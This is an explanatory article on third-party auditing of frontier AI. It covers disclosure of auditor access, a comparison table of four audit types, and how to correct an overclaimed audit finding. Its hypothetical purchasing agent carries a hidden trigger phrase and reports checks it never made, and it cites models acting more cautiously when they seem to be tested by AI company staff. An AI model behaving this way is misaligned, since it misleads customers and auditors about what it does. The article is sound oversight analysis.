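- who the auditors are
- what they examined, and what would make the findings out of date
- how they examined it
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

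For all six, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits. The "card" can be a section of an existing report.

Published evaluations have often left this information out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published from 2023 to early 2025 by developers and outside groups. Only seven gave any details of the evaluators' access or resources, and none of the seven earned full marks for it. Three reports described how the organisation had selected evaluators or handled conflicts of interest, and none stated what would make its findings obsolete. All 20 gave at least an overview of their procedures, but a reader usually could not learn what the evaluators had been unable to do.

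Only two of the 21 rules and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed asked for a statement of the evaluators' access and resources.

The sample is small and nearly two years old, and the scores measure how complete a report is, not how good the evaluation was. Filling in a card also takes time, and evaluators may have only a few days. Readers can't easily check whether a card is accurate. But recording the length of an evaluation and the type of access takes only a few minutes, so lack of time isn't a good reason to leave them out.

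Some recent reports disclose their limits much better. Jurkovic and colleagues began their October review of Anthropic's risk report with a statement of scope and access, which disclosed that they did not have the access Anthropic had since announced for independent evaluators. METR went further in November and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions.

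METR also worded its conclusion carefully in its other November review. It agreed that catastrophic risks from "July 15th models" *were* low, which limits the finding to those models at that time.

A statement of access should probably include the identity the auditors used. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce found that advanced models gave more cautious answers when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a test from a staff account may not fully represent what customers see.

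If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. They compare this to accounting, where an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. It seems safer for the auditor to say that they could not reach a conclusion than to assume guilt, since a company may refuse for reasons unrelated to the fault in question.

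New state laws could make such statements routine. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, California will convene working groups to set standards for AI auditors and will ban unregistered auditors from offering audits. Virginia is studying a licensing system, and Illinois's law includes rules on publishing audit results. California's working groups could adopt something like the audit card as a minimum standard.

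### Four audits of the purchasing agent

Suppose four auditors examine the purchasing agent and its maker, each with a different kind of access:

- **API only:** the auditor sends bids and orders to the live agent from a customer account.
- **Agent traces:** the auditor reads records of the live agent's past runs, including its tool calls.
- **Full model internals:** the auditor has the weights of the model on sale and can run it on separate machines.
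- **Company-wide access:** the auditor can see records, settings and systems and talk to staff, but has limited time.

| Fault | API only | Agent traces | Full model internals | Company-wide access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional bias | **Found:** paired bids reveal it | **Possibly found:** past bids rarely match closely, so it takes many runs | **Found:** the auditor can run paired bids on the model | **Possibly found:** only if the auditor makes time for paired bids |
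| Trigger phrase | **Invisible:** test bids will almost certainly not contain it | **Possibly found:** a past bid may have contained it | **Possibly found:** a search of the internals may succeed, with no guarantee | **Possibly found:** the training data may contain planted examples |
| Filter switched off | **Found:** fraudulent test orders go through | **Possibly found:** only if the traces include the filter's results | **Invisible:** the weights are the same either way | **Found:** the live settings show it |
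| Checks never made | **Invisible:** the report reads the same either way | **Found:** no tool call matches the reported check | **Possibly found:** simulated runs may reveal the habit, but not which real checks the agent skipped | **Possibly found:** only if the auditor reads the right traces |
| Riskier internal model | **Invisible:** customers can't reach it | **Invisible:** its runs are not in the agent's traces | **Invisible:** it has different weights | **Found:** computing records and engineers reveal it |

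Only the auditor with company-wide access could find any of the five faults, but that auditor is certain to find only two. The API auditor also finds two, at a fraction of the cost. Together, the four auditors would find every fault except possibly the trigger phrase, so even a combined report should not claim that the model has no hidden trigger.

These entries assume that the customer account reaches the live product and that the traces record every tool call.

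### Correcting an overclaim

Suppose the API auditor reports the regional bias and the missing filter, and the company repairs both. The auditor runs some more tests, finds nothing wrong, and writes:

> Our audit confirms that the company's AI contains no hidden triggers and makes every check it reports.

The auditor has no evidence for either claim. A corrected version would be:

> From 2 to 20 November 2026, we sent 3,000 ordinary bids to version 4.1 of the live purchasing agent through a customer account, and found that price, quality and delivery explained every recommendation it made. We had no access to the model's weights, its training data or the agent's traces, so we could not rule out a hidden trigger or verify that the agent made the checks it reported. We did not examine the company's other models. These findings apply only until the company changes the agent's model or configuration.

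The auditor could add the 3/n rule's upper bound on the rate of unexplained recommendations, which is about one in 1,000 for bids of the same kind.

The company will probably want to put only the first sentence on its website. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. This auditor should refuse to attest to the summary unless it also includes the second and third sentences.
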